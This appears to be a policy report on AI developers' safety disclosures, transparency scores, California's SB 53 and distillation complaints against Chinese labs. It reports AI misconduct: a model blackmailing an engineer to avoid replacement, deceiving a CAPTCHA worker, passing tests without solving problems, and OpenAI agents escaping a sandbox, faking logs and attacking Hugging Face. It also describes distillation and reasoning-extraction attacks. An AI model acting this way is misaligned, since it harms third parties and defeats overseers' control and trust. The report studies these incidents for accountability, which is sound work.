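Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro free for anyone to use on 25 March 2025 and promoted it as its most capable model, but published nothing about safety tests. PauseAI's *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* gives a chronology of what followed. PauseAI is not neutral, since it campaigns for a halt to frontier development, but the dates are easy to check. On 3 April, Google's head of product for Gemini told TechCrunch that the company had not published a card because it considered the release "experimental".

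Fortune (2025) contrasted the missing card with the promises Google had made to the White House in 2023 and at an international summit in 2024. When the magazine asked whether UK AISI had helped test the model, Google did not answer directly and said only that it had done its own testing before release.

The card Google published on 16 April was six pages long, and one AI governance expert called it "meager" and "worrisome", according to Fortune (2025). Google did not mention outside testing in the card. On 28 April, 34 days after the model's release, the company added a reference to "third party external testers" without naming any.

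In August, about 60 UK parliamentarians signed an open letter to Google DeepMind, organised by PauseAI. They called the delay "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public" and asked for a timetable for future safety reports. Des Browne, a former defence secretary, warned of a dangerous race if leading companies treated such commitments as optional. Google DeepMind told TIME that it was keeping its public commitments and that UK AISI and other outside testers had checked its models, including Gemini 2.5.

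The letter was dated 157 days after the model's release on 25 March. British lawmakers learned from an American magazine that their own government's institute, UK AISI, had tested the model, but the statement did not specify when. If the tests took place before the release, Google had gone five months without disclosing something that reflected well on it. The lawmakers' case was stronger than they knew if the tests came later.

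PauseAI accuses Google of explicitly violating the Seoul text, under which companies are to explain how governments are involved in their risk assessments, "if at all". Google did eventually explain. Neither that passage nor the White House commitments on publishing reports set a deadline, so Google could publish three weeks late and still claim to have met its commitments. The parliamentarians requested a timetable, which would have supplied the missing deadline.

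### What companies admit in their cards

Developers have included some unflattering results in their system cards. In its March 2023 card for GPT-4, OpenAI described how the model got a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that keeps out bots, by pretending to have poor eyesight. In its May 2025 card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic described an invented office scenario in which the model learns that an engineer is about to replace it and is having an affair. In one version of the test, the model tried to blackmail him in 84% of runs. Anthropic also reported in the card that Apollo Research, an outside group, had tested an early version of the model and advised against releasing it.

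Some cards also cover unwanted behaviors that models learn in training. Anthropic reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes produced code that passed a particular set of tests without solving the general problem. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) credits Alibaba Cloud with being more open than its peers about its models' tendency to misbehave.

The admission in a system card that should worry a government most is that the model can tell when it is being tested, because this casts doubt on the rest of the card. Claude Sonnet 4.5 remarked that it might be in a test in about 13% of the conversations that Anthropic's automated auditor generated. In the worst case, a model misbehaves only when it does not recognise a test. If it recognises a share *a* of its tests and its true rate of misbehaviour is *u*, the testers measure (1 − *a*)*u*. With *a* at 13%, the true rate is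 about 15% higher than the measured one, which would hardly change a decision. But a model can recognise a test without remarking on it. If it recognised 80% of its tests, the true rate would be five times the measured one.

### What the cards leave out

Nearly all of these admissions concern laboratory events without a victim. The break-ins of 2026 are missing from the cards, often because the developer did not yet know about them. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February, six months before it discovered that model's January break-in.

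A model that is never released normally has no system card, so the prototype that entered Australia's Medicare portal did not need one. OpenAI applies its *Frontier Governance Framework* to models it has deployed externally, and to internal ones only "in some cases". When a model is released, staff may already have been using it for some time. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside testing of its flagship had finished only after a period of broad internal use. No other company disclosed this timing, so the others may do no better.

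Break-ins at the company itself rarely appear either. OpenAI's framework lists protections for model weights, such as encryption, logging and approval by several people, but the list doesn't show whether they have ever failed. The Future of Life Institute gave up on grading companies' spending to protect their weights because companies seldom disclose it.

System cards sometimes include outside testers' negative findings, as they did with Apollo's. OpenAI, by contrast, left the American and British institutes' results out of its o1 card. Outsiders can't measure how often companies omit findings, because they can't see the unpublished ones. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that almost no company obtained a truly independent review of its safety tests. Google DeepMind and OpenAI offer to pay their testers, and other companies disclose little about whether testers are free to publish.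 Payment doesn't make a finding false, but a reader would want to know who could have stopped its publication.

### Scoring the companies' openness

Two projects have tried to turn all this into scores. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, which cover the data, labour and computing power used to build a model, the model's properties and risks, and its use after release. Seven companies submitted reports on their own practices, and the researchers gathered the information for the other six, including Anthropic and xAI. Companies could then contest or clarify their scores.

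The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, close to the 37 of 2023. Part of the decline is because the researchers changed many indicators and added companies such as xAI, which scored 14. But every frontier developer scored in both years also declined. OpenAI lost 14 points and Meta lost 29, about half of its earlier score. Some companies had stopped disclosing things they used to disclose, which a change of indicators cannot explain.

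The high scores are of limited use to a safety official. IBM came first with 95, but governments are not mainly worried about IBM's models. Much of the index covers matters such as how a company acquired its data, and a developer could raise its score considerably without revealing anything about a dangerous ability. The findings on testing are more relevant. Wan and colleagues found that companies often published too little about their methods for outsiders to repeat the tests, and that none adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests. A model trained on the test questions can score well without having the ability the test is meant to measure.

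The Future of Life Institute's index is closer to governments' concerns. Seven experts graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators, public evidence up to 3 June 2026 and a survey that five of the companies answered. The experts chose their own weights within each area. The overall score is the average of the six area scores, on the US grade-point scale, where an A is 4.0.

| Developer | Change in Transparency Index, 2024–25 | AI Safety Index, overall | AI Safety Index, information sharing |
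|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | −5 | C+ (2.66) | B+ |
| OpenAI | −14 | C (2.28) | B− |
| Google DeepMind (Google in the Transparency Index) | −6 | C (2.01) | B− |
| Meta | −29 | D+ (1.32) | D+ |
| xAI | New in 2025 | F (0.65) | D |

(The institute also calls OpenAI's 2.28 a C+ at one point, but the C fits the way it rounded Anthropic's score.)

All five developers scored at least as well on information sharing as they did overall. However, two of the ten indicators in the information-sharing grade reward a company for answering the institute's own survey and for endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence. A company could therefore be frank about its incidents and still score lower because it disagrees with the institute about superintelligence.

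The bigger weakness, which the institute acknowledges, is that the experts had to assume official reports were truthful. They ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment on evidence up to 3 June. By then, its agents had found a way from an internal server to the open internet and had been posting on a German wiki for three weeks. None of this was public, so the grade could not reflect it.

### California's duty to publish

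Since 1 January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, also known as SB 53, has required developers to publish a transparency report before or at the moment they deploy a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* reproduces the text. Every frontier developer must list basic facts such as the release date, the intended uses and any restrictions. The large developers must also summarise:

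- their assessments of catastrophic risk, and the results;
- how far outside evaluators were involved;
- what else they did to follow their own published safety framework.

A system card that contains this information satisfies the law. If a rule like this had applied in 2025, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had counted as a frontier model under it, Google would have had to publish on 25 March and state whether outsiders had taken part. It would not have had to name them.

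Developers have considerable discretion under this duty. They explain in their own frameworks how they decide when a modified model has changed enough to need a new report, so an argument like OpenAI's over GPT-4.1 might still work. They may also redact passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must then describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years.

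The section does not require system cards to disclose break-ins. It also does not require large developers to publish the summaries of internal risks that they send to the state, normally every three months. A foreign government that reads a lawful card may therefore learn nothing about the developer's unreleased models.

The Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025). But Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law provides no systematic way to check compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's own suspicions. The group wants stronger rules and has an interest in stressing the gaps, but the first accusation did come from a watchdog outside the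 government. OpenAI also urged California to add rules to the law in August 2026, Fortune (2026) reports.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The Midas Project, Tyler Johnston's watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking California's new AI safety law within days of GPT-5.3-Codex's release in February 2026. The model had a system card, but Midas said OpenAI had not followed its own safety framework, which the law makes binding. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that Altman called GPT-5.3-Codex the first model to reach the "high" level of cybersecurity risk in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The framework requires such models to have special safeguards against deception, sabotage of safety research and the hiding of abilities. Midas said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place.

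OpenAI answered that the safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report released with the model.

That defence succeeds only if OpenAI is right about both the framework's wording and the model. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode wrote that the framework didn't look ambiguous to him. Companies may change their frameworks, but they have to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. If the condition about autonomy was new, a remark in a system card was probably the wrong way to introduce it. If OpenAI had always meant the condition to apply, it could have written it down before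 the release, as Midas argued.

To assess GPT-5.3-Codex's autonomy, OpenAI relied on indirect tests and the judgment of its internal experts, and it has acknowledged that it has no definitive way to measure autonomy. Midas pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led international comparisons of how well models complete tasks on their own. That does not prove that GPT-5.3-Codex had the kind of autonomy the framework describes, but it makes OpenAI's confidence harder to accept on trust.

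The law excuses misleading statements that a company made in good faith and with reasonable grounds. The exception covers only statements, so it would not excuse a failure to apply the safeguards. The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no ruling on the complaint has become public.

Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI*, a Romanian summary of reporting by Fortune, recounts how Midas widened its accusations in September. By then OpenAI had adopted the *Frontier Governance Framework* as its official framework under the California law. It has four risk categories (hacking, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control) and defines three tiers for each except harmful manipulation. Midas found no tiers in the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had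 graded the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which according to Midas has no separate category for loss of control. OpenAI described in Astra's card how it monitors the model for misaligned behaviour in real time, but a reader could not tell which tier the model was in or whether the safeguards matched that tier.

OpenAI denied any violation. It said that the Preparedness Framework remained the basis of its approach to the most serious risks, and that the newer document explained how its practices met the legal requirements. The text partly supports OpenAI, which promised to use tiers only "where appropriate and practicable", called most of the loss-of-control tiers exploratory, and did not expressly promise to publish a tier for every model. The statute helps Midas more, because it requires a summary of the results of assessments under the official framework. If OpenAI assigned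 the tiers but did not publish them, the published summary seems incomplete. If it never assigned them, it would have to show why doing so was not practicable for a model it had rated "critical" for hacking.

On 16 November California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. His office said the company had "misled and endangered the public", according to Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) quotes his complaint, which alleges that OpenAI's lack of transparency and its "misrepresentations" hide the true extent of its violations. OpenAI replied that he was singling it out for a problem that every major developer has, and pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published.

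The suit's two claims are unfair competition and public nuisance, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The state is asking for $2,500 from each defendant per violation, compared with a maximum of $1 million under the transparency law. It also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. No court has ruled on the allegations.

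## Reports to US policymakers about copied models and smuggled chips

On 10 June 2026 Anthropic wrote to Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, the two senior members of the US Senate Banking Committee, accusing people linked to the Chinese company Alibaba of copying Claude. It gave the dates of the campaign and the number of accounts and exchanges involved, Euronext reports. The campaign had ended five days before the letter. Developers have voluntarily made complaints like this since early 2025, and the US government has acted on some of them.

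### How a rival copies a model through an API

Developers sell access to their models through an API, an interface that lets a customer's software send requests automatically. To distil a model, a rival sends it many prompts, saves the answers and trains a "student" model to give similar ones. If the prompts are *x*₁ to *x*ₙ and the saved answers are *y*₁ to *y*ₙ, the simplest method adjusts the student's parameters *θ* to minimise

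−Σ log *p*_θ(*yᵢ* | *xᵢ*),

where *p*_θ is the probability that the student gives to each answer. As the sum falls, the student becomes more likely to write what the stronger model wrote. The rival never needs the stronger model's weights.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes more elaborate versions. The Chinese developer DeepSeek allegedly had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria, to use the grades as rewards in training. It also reportedly asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step, which gives the student model a method to imitate as well as a result.

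Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. The company says Chinese labs therefore buy it from resellers that run large networks of fraudulent accounts and replace each account that Anthropic bans. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the labs' requests with those of unrelated customers.

A request for Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning can look innocent on its own. Anthropic becomes suspicious when hundreds of accounts send tens of thousands of variations, all aimed at the same narrow ability. Shared payment methods and synchronised timing help it link the accounts, which matters because each account's activity can look normal. In the Alibaba case, almost 25,000 accounts made 28.8 million exchanges over 45 days. That is about 640,000 a day in total, but only about 26 per account, which is unremarkable for a programmer.

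Anthropic says it used further evidence to work out who was behind the accounts: internet addresses, technical data attached to the requests and, in some cases, what other companies had seen. In one campaign, the technical data matched the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models.

### The accusations from 2025 to 2026

Suspicion of DeepSeek began before it released R1 in January 2025. In 2024, Microsoft researchers noticed people allegedly affiliated with the company taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API, according to Just Security. After R1 came out, David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. Taipei Times (2026) reports that OpenAI began raising the matter privately soon after the release.

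OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China in a memo on 12 February 2026 that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had developed ways around its access restrictions, using outside routing services to hide where requests came from. It wrote that the employees had also written code to collect outputs for distillation automatically. DeepSeek did not immediately respond to Reuters, whose report appeared in The News. OpenAI released the memo publicly, according to FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China’s DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026).

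Google Threat Intelligence Group published its own account that day. *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts intended to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning, which Google normally summarises for users. Google says it recognised the attack as it happened and protected the reasoning. It blames private companies and researchers around the world for such attempts, but doesn't name a company or country.

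Yusuf Mahmood's written testimony to the House Select Committee in April did not reflect that restraint. He said that all the major US developers, including Google, had accused Chinese companies of distillation attacks, and he cited Google's report in support.

Anthropic went furthest in naming and counting. The first three rows below come from its February post and the fourth from its June letter.

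| Accused company | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, politically safe answers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Use of tools, coding, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding, use of tools |
| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | Software engineering, reasoning by agents |

The first three companies allegedly used about 24,000 accounts between them. DeepSeek made less than 1% of their exchanges. It sometimes asked for harmless-sounding replies to questions about dissidents and party leaders. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek wanted these replies to train its own models to avoid censored subjects.

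Anthropic discovered MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. So Anthropic must have watched the campaign for some time, either to learn from it or because banning the accounts did not stop it.

More accusations followed in September. By then, Anthropic had attributed campaigns to seven Chinese labs, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had disrupted an attempt to extract its models' protected reasoning and linked part of the attempt to people associated with Moonshot.

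### What Washington did with the reports

On 22 April 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, introduced a week earlier. The bill would require official assessments of these attacks, create a public list of those responsible and authorise sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. In mid-November a student commentator was still urging Congress to pass it (Hansen, 2026, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*).

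Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, sent federal agencies a memorandum, NSTM-4, the day after the committee acted and two months after Anthropic's post. It concerned "industrial-scale" distillation by foreign entities based mainly in China. Kratsios promised to share the government's intelligence with American developers and to explore ways of holding the copiers accountable. Bloomberg Government's *US Seeks to Halt US AI Model ‘Exploitation’ by Chinese Rivals* (2026) called this the first major US response to the companies' complaints. Defense One (2026) reports that Kratsios named no Chinese company in the memo.

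The companies also helped each other through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers. In February the Forum warned in its *Issue Brief* (2026) that a copier can reproduce a model's abilities without its safety measures, but it defended authorised distillation. An analysis by Fudan University in Shanghai treats this cooperation as part of a coordinated effort by American government and industry against Chinese AI.

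On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and CISA named six companies in a joint advisory: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (also called Zhipu, a signatory of the Seoul commitments). The agencies wrote that copying was the core of these companies' development strategy, and listed the American models each one had used. Moonshot allegedly distilled 18, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*.

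The agencies were more careful about Beijing's role, writing that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* notes that this is a much weaker claim than alleging that Beijing directed them.

The advisory also recommends that developers subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers, without telling them. This could spoil a rival's training data, but a wrongly suspected customer would get worse answers and have no way of knowing. The agencies suggested informing legitimate researchers, but that protects only the people a developer can recognise as legitimate.

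The US has been slower to punish Chinese developers. It came close to putting DeepSeek on the Entity List, which restricts exports to the organisations on it, because of DeepSeek's alleged work for China's military and intelligence services. According to *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China’s military and intelligence* (Collins, 2026), the White House held back to avoid raising tensions before President Trump's meeting with China's leader, Xi Jinping. By mid-October the US had not added any Chinese developer to the list for distillation (Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*).

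Congress has also not settled what counts as an attack. Two representatives introduced a bill on 22 October that would have NIST work with the industry on a definition and on voluntary standards for detection and prevention (MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*).

### Smuggled chips and rented computing power

Anthropic also warned publicly in 2025 that smugglers were getting restricted chips into China, and the chipmaker Nvidia rejected its account. Anthropic is a less reliable source on smuggling than on copying, because it holds the records of who used Claude but does not ship or track Nvidia's chips. Both companies also had money at stake, since export controls slow Anthropic's Chinese competitors and cost Nvidia sales.

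Anthropic connects the two complaints. In its February post, it argued that much of Chinese labs' progress depends on abilities taken from American models and is wrongly taken as proof that export controls have failed. It added that copying on this scale requires advanced chips, so tighter controls would also limit the copying. In July it again urged tighter controls, citing distillation as a reason (Seth (2026), in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*).

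This argument makes export controls hard to judge by their results, because the controls seem to work if Chinese models lag, while any catching up is put down to copying. The argument is also only partly right about chips. A lab needs them to train on the copied answers, but the American developer's or its cloud provider's computers produce those answers. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation was attractive because one expensive query could be used repeatedly, according to NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*. Distillation may therefore weaken the controls more than they limit it.

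The US has since restricted another way around its chip export controls, renting chips abroad. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November covers certain overseas data centres that supply large amounts of advanced computing power to companies headquartered in China. Some operators that already do this must get permission by 17 February 2027 to continue. VOA cites a person familiar with Moonshot's operations as saying that losing all overseas computing power could lengthen the time between its major releases from about six months to more than a year. The government may have had many reasons for the rule, which would restrict even a Chinese lab that had never copied a model.

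### What outsiders can check

Anthropic wrote in February that it was publishing its findings "to make the evidence available to everyone with a stake in the outcome", but the post consists mostly of conclusions. It includes totals, descriptions of the methods and one approximate example of a prompt, and omits internet addresses, account details and samples of the traffic. Anthropic says it shares technical indicators with other developers, cloud providers and "relevant authorities", but anyone else has to trust its count and attribution.

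The count could be too high or too low. Resellers mixed the labs' requests with other customers', so Anthropic had to decide which exchanges belonged to which lab, and it has not explained how. It also could count only the exchanges it detected. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that copiers also buy records of conversations that other people had through legitimate accounts. A developer would see nothing unusual in those conversations when they took place.

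Outsiders can't tell how much of the September advisory came from the companies it was meant to protect, so it may not be independent confirmation. The agencies may well have had their own intelligence, but Anthropic had been sharing its indicators with authorities for months by then, and the agencies described the same trick of asking a model to narrate the reasoning behind a finished answer. CyberScoop's summary also lists Grok 4 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and another model, but xAI released Grok 4 about six months after R1. Grok 4 could have helped with a later version of R1 or with the other model.

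The best outside evidence comes from China. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents, and found that distillation from American models had spread from academic experiments into industry. In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 to help train an Alibaba model. These documents make the accusations more plausible by showing that the practice is common, but they do not confirm the fake accounts or Anthropic's totals.

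The accused companies have said little. None of the six responded to The Next Web about the advisory. Moonshot told Chinese media that its Kimi K3 model improved because of changes to its architecture, not distillation. PC Gamer reports that the Chinese embassy called the White House's claims in April "pure slander". Chinese officials were milder in private talks with the US Commerce Department in July. They defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting where it amounted to intellectual property theft, but made no firm commitment.

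### How much the copying could have helped

Even millions of exchanges with Claude contain little text compared with a model's training data. Suppose that MiniMax's 13 million exchanges averaged 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words) each, and that its model learned its basic abilities from 15 trillion tokens. The copied text would then equal about 0.17% of that training data, too little for any lab to build a frontier model from it alone.

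Copied answers are more useful in post-training, the later stage when a developer refines how the model does particular tasks. The Shanghai researchers turned their 5,000 answers into 10,750 training examples in two languages. MiniMax allegedly copied about 1,200 times that number, and even DeepSeek allegedly copied 14 times as many. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told VOA that measures against distillation would mainly affect the updates Chinese labs release between flagship models, whereas limits on computing power would affect the flagships.

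So the copying could have mattered a good deal for coding and tool use, the abilities that Moonshot and MiniMax allegedly pursued. The agencies' claim that copying is the core of all six companies' strategy is much harder to support. Testing it properly would require training the same model with and without the copied answers and comparing the results. Only the Chinese labs could run this test on their own models, and they have no reason to publish the result.

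The agencies also criticized DeepSeek's well-known training cost figure of $5.6 million because it leaves out the data acquired through distillation. At an assumed ten cents an exchange, the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic counted would have cost DeepSeek $15,000. DeepSeek allegedly copied other companies' models too, so the total could have been higher, but the more important omission is what American developers spent creating the abilities that DeepSeek copied.

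The technology blog Interconnected argued that smaller Chinese labs distil other developers' models because they lack data, and that China's big technology companies depend on distillation much less. It noted that Anthropic had not caught any of the big companies doing it. Anthropic has since accused Alibaba, one of the largest, which weakens that argument.

### Commercial interest and double standards

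These reports serve the companies that make them. Investors are less likely to pay a high price for a model that a competitor can copy cheaply. Osmonbekov (2026) points out that US export controls do not cover unauthorised distillation, so Anthropic was asking for protection it did not yet have. It sent the Alibaba letter before a Senate hearing on AI. According to Lawfare, Anthropic warned in the letter that the copying turned hundreds of billions of dollars of American investment into "a massive subsidy for our geopolitical competitors".

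Critics add that American developers trained their own models on other people's work. Authors, artists and media organisations are suing them for this. The developers object to copying that breaks their terms of service, but Reuters notes that distillation is not in itself illegal. After Anthropic's February post, Fortune (2026) asked where theft ends and standard industry practice begins.

Some proposed definitions depend on nationality. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) defines "adversarial distillation" as unauthorised copying for the benefit of a foreign adversary or a company under its control. An American start-up that used the same fake accounts to build a model for American customers would fall outside this definition, although it would do Anthropic similar commercial harm.

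Anthropic and the Frontier Model Forum worry that copied models will lack safeguards against helping with weapons or hacking. That risk affects the public, so it would justify telling the government even if Anthropic had no Chinese competitors. The argument would be stronger if developers also published tests showing which dangerous abilities and safeguards the suspected copies retained.

### Compared with reports on their own failures

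The table sets two reports about rivals beside two about OpenAI's own agents.

| Report | First known government recipient | What it contained | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI on DeepSeek, February 2026 | A House committee | Company named, methods described | About a year after its first private complaints |
| Anthropic on Alibaba, June 2026 | Two senators and White House officials | Company named, dates, accounts and exchanges | 5 days after the campaign ended, 49 after it began |
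| OpenAI on Hugging Face, July 2026 | Unnamed US authorities | Content of the private notice unknown | Apparently within 3 days of discovery |
| OpenAI on the Medicare portal, September 2026 | A public inbox at Services Australia | Method and web address, but wrong or incomplete about credentials | 83 days after the intrusion |

The clearest difference is who received the reports. The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude* confirms that Anthropic's claims about Alibaba went to senators and White House officials, who could change policy. OpenAI reported the Medicare breach to an inbox for security tips. Members of Congress also had to ask OpenAI for information about its own agents, including in a letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar that asked the company to release the logs of the Hugging Face incident.

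Reporting speed differs less than the Alibaba letter suggests. Anthropic has not said when it discovered the Alibaba campaign, so it could have taken anywhere from a few days to seven weeks to report it. OpenAI told Hugging Face about the July break-in within a day of tracing it to OpenAI's own agents, faster than any distillation report with known dates.

Developers' reports about their own failures are better supported by evidence than their reports about copied models, at least in the Hugging Face case. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research examine the agents' behaviour in that case, and the two groups corrected OpenAI's explanation of the motive. No outside group is known to have examined the 28.8 million exchanges that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba. Anthropic was already preparing records of its hacking tests for METR in August. It could offer an outside group its distillation records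 on similar terms, with other customers' data removed.

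## Laws that require developers to report

Between October 2023 and January 2025, a presidential order required American developers to tell the federal government about their most powerful models. No federal law has replaced it. Three states have since passed reporting laws, but only California's was in force during the incidents of 2026. State officials concluded that this law did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack.

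### The federal duty that lapsed

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It used the Defense Production Act to require developers to report to the Commerce Department. The Act dates from the Korean War and gives the president certain powers over industry. The duty to report applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data was mainly biological sequences such as DNA. Developers had to describe training runs they had started or planned, say who held the model weights and how the weights were protected, and share the results of tests in which people tried to make the model do harm.

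The federal government was legally entitled to know about weaknesses found in testing, before anyone was hurt. The order was weaker on incidents. Developers had to describe how they protected model weights, but the order did not expressly require them to report a theft. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly. It had not finalized the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

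### The three state laws

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53 in September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill, SB 1047. The law firm ZwillGen lists what the new bill left out, including yearly outside audits, the ability to shut a model down completely and a 72-hour limit for reporting incidents. Americans for Responsible Innovation quotes Newsom as saying that SB 53 "does a little, not enough".

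New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use nearly the same definitions. The table draws on the statutory texts and on Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Who receives reports | Cal OES | DIGIT | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
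| Usual deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a finding or reasonable belief | 72 hours from a reasonable belief |
| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Independent audits | None | None | Yearly, from 2028 |
| First yearly summary of incidents due | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |

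New York Governor Kathy Hochul had proposed a 15-day deadline, like California's, and a duty to report only incidents that had definitely happened, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). Legislators secured a 72-hour deadline and a lower standard of proof. This makes it harder for a developer to delay a report by continuing to investigate, as OpenAI did over the Medicare breach.

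All three laws use the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The count includes later fine-tuning, so a developer can cross the threshold by improving an older model. But only large developers, with yearly revenue above $500 million, face civil penalties for failing to report. A start-up with $400 million in revenue would have to report but could not be fined under these laws for failing to do so. In California, a $1 million fine would be about 0.2% of yearly revenue for the smallest company the state can fine.

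The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is also limited to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state. A developer could argue that a prototype its staff run entirely in California falls outside the law.

### Four kinds of critical safety incident

A developer has to report only a "critical safety incident". The text of the California law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), recognises four kinds, and the other two states copied them:

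- **Stolen or altered weights:** someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or takes them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- **Catastrophic harm:** a "catastrophic risk" comes true and does harm.
- **Loss of control:** the developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- **Deception:** a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to bring out such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

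A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

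The 24-hour deadline applies only to an event that is already a critical safety incident. A user telling a chatbot about plans for a shooting is not such an incident. The murders in British Columbia, in which eight people died, were not one either, because no model had escaped anyone's control and the number of victims was far below 50.

### Applying the definition to Hugging Face

Nobody was physically hurt in the Hugging Face attack, so it does not fit the categories for stolen weights or loss of control. The agents took credentials, internal data and code, but no public estimate of the damage comes near $1 billion, so the attack does not fit the catastrophic harm category either. The remaining category is deception. In July, Arnold and Llerena found it uncertain whether the attack met each element of that category. METR and Redwood have since published findings on how the agents behaved,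 which change part of the answer.

| Element | For reporting | Against reporting |
|---|---|---|
| The model deceived its developer | Agents faked parts of their activity logs and wanted improper answers to look legitimate | Agents may mostly have used every available means to finish the task |
| It did so to get around controls or monitoring | Agents left an isolated environment and took over an internal server | Their main aim in attacking Hugging Face was to learn how the scoring worked |
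| This happened outside an evaluation designed to elicit it | The test measured hacking, not deception or attacks on real companies | The agents were taking a hacking test with their safety filters off |
| It showed materially increased catastrophic risk | About 700 agents attacked a real company together, without instructions | Nobody was hurt and the financial harm was limited |

In July, there was little public evidence that the agents had tried to hide anything. The evidence of deception is much stronger now that Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, has reported METR's finding about the faked logs.

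Commentators disagree about the exception for evaluations. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exception more narrowly, and the wording supports them. The exception covers an evaluation designed to elicit "this behavior", which here means deceiving the developer, whereas a test of whether a model can exploit software flaws has a different purpose. If KQED were right, a developer could avoid the duty to report by citing any test in progress, even though a model is most likely to run without its usual safeguards during testing.

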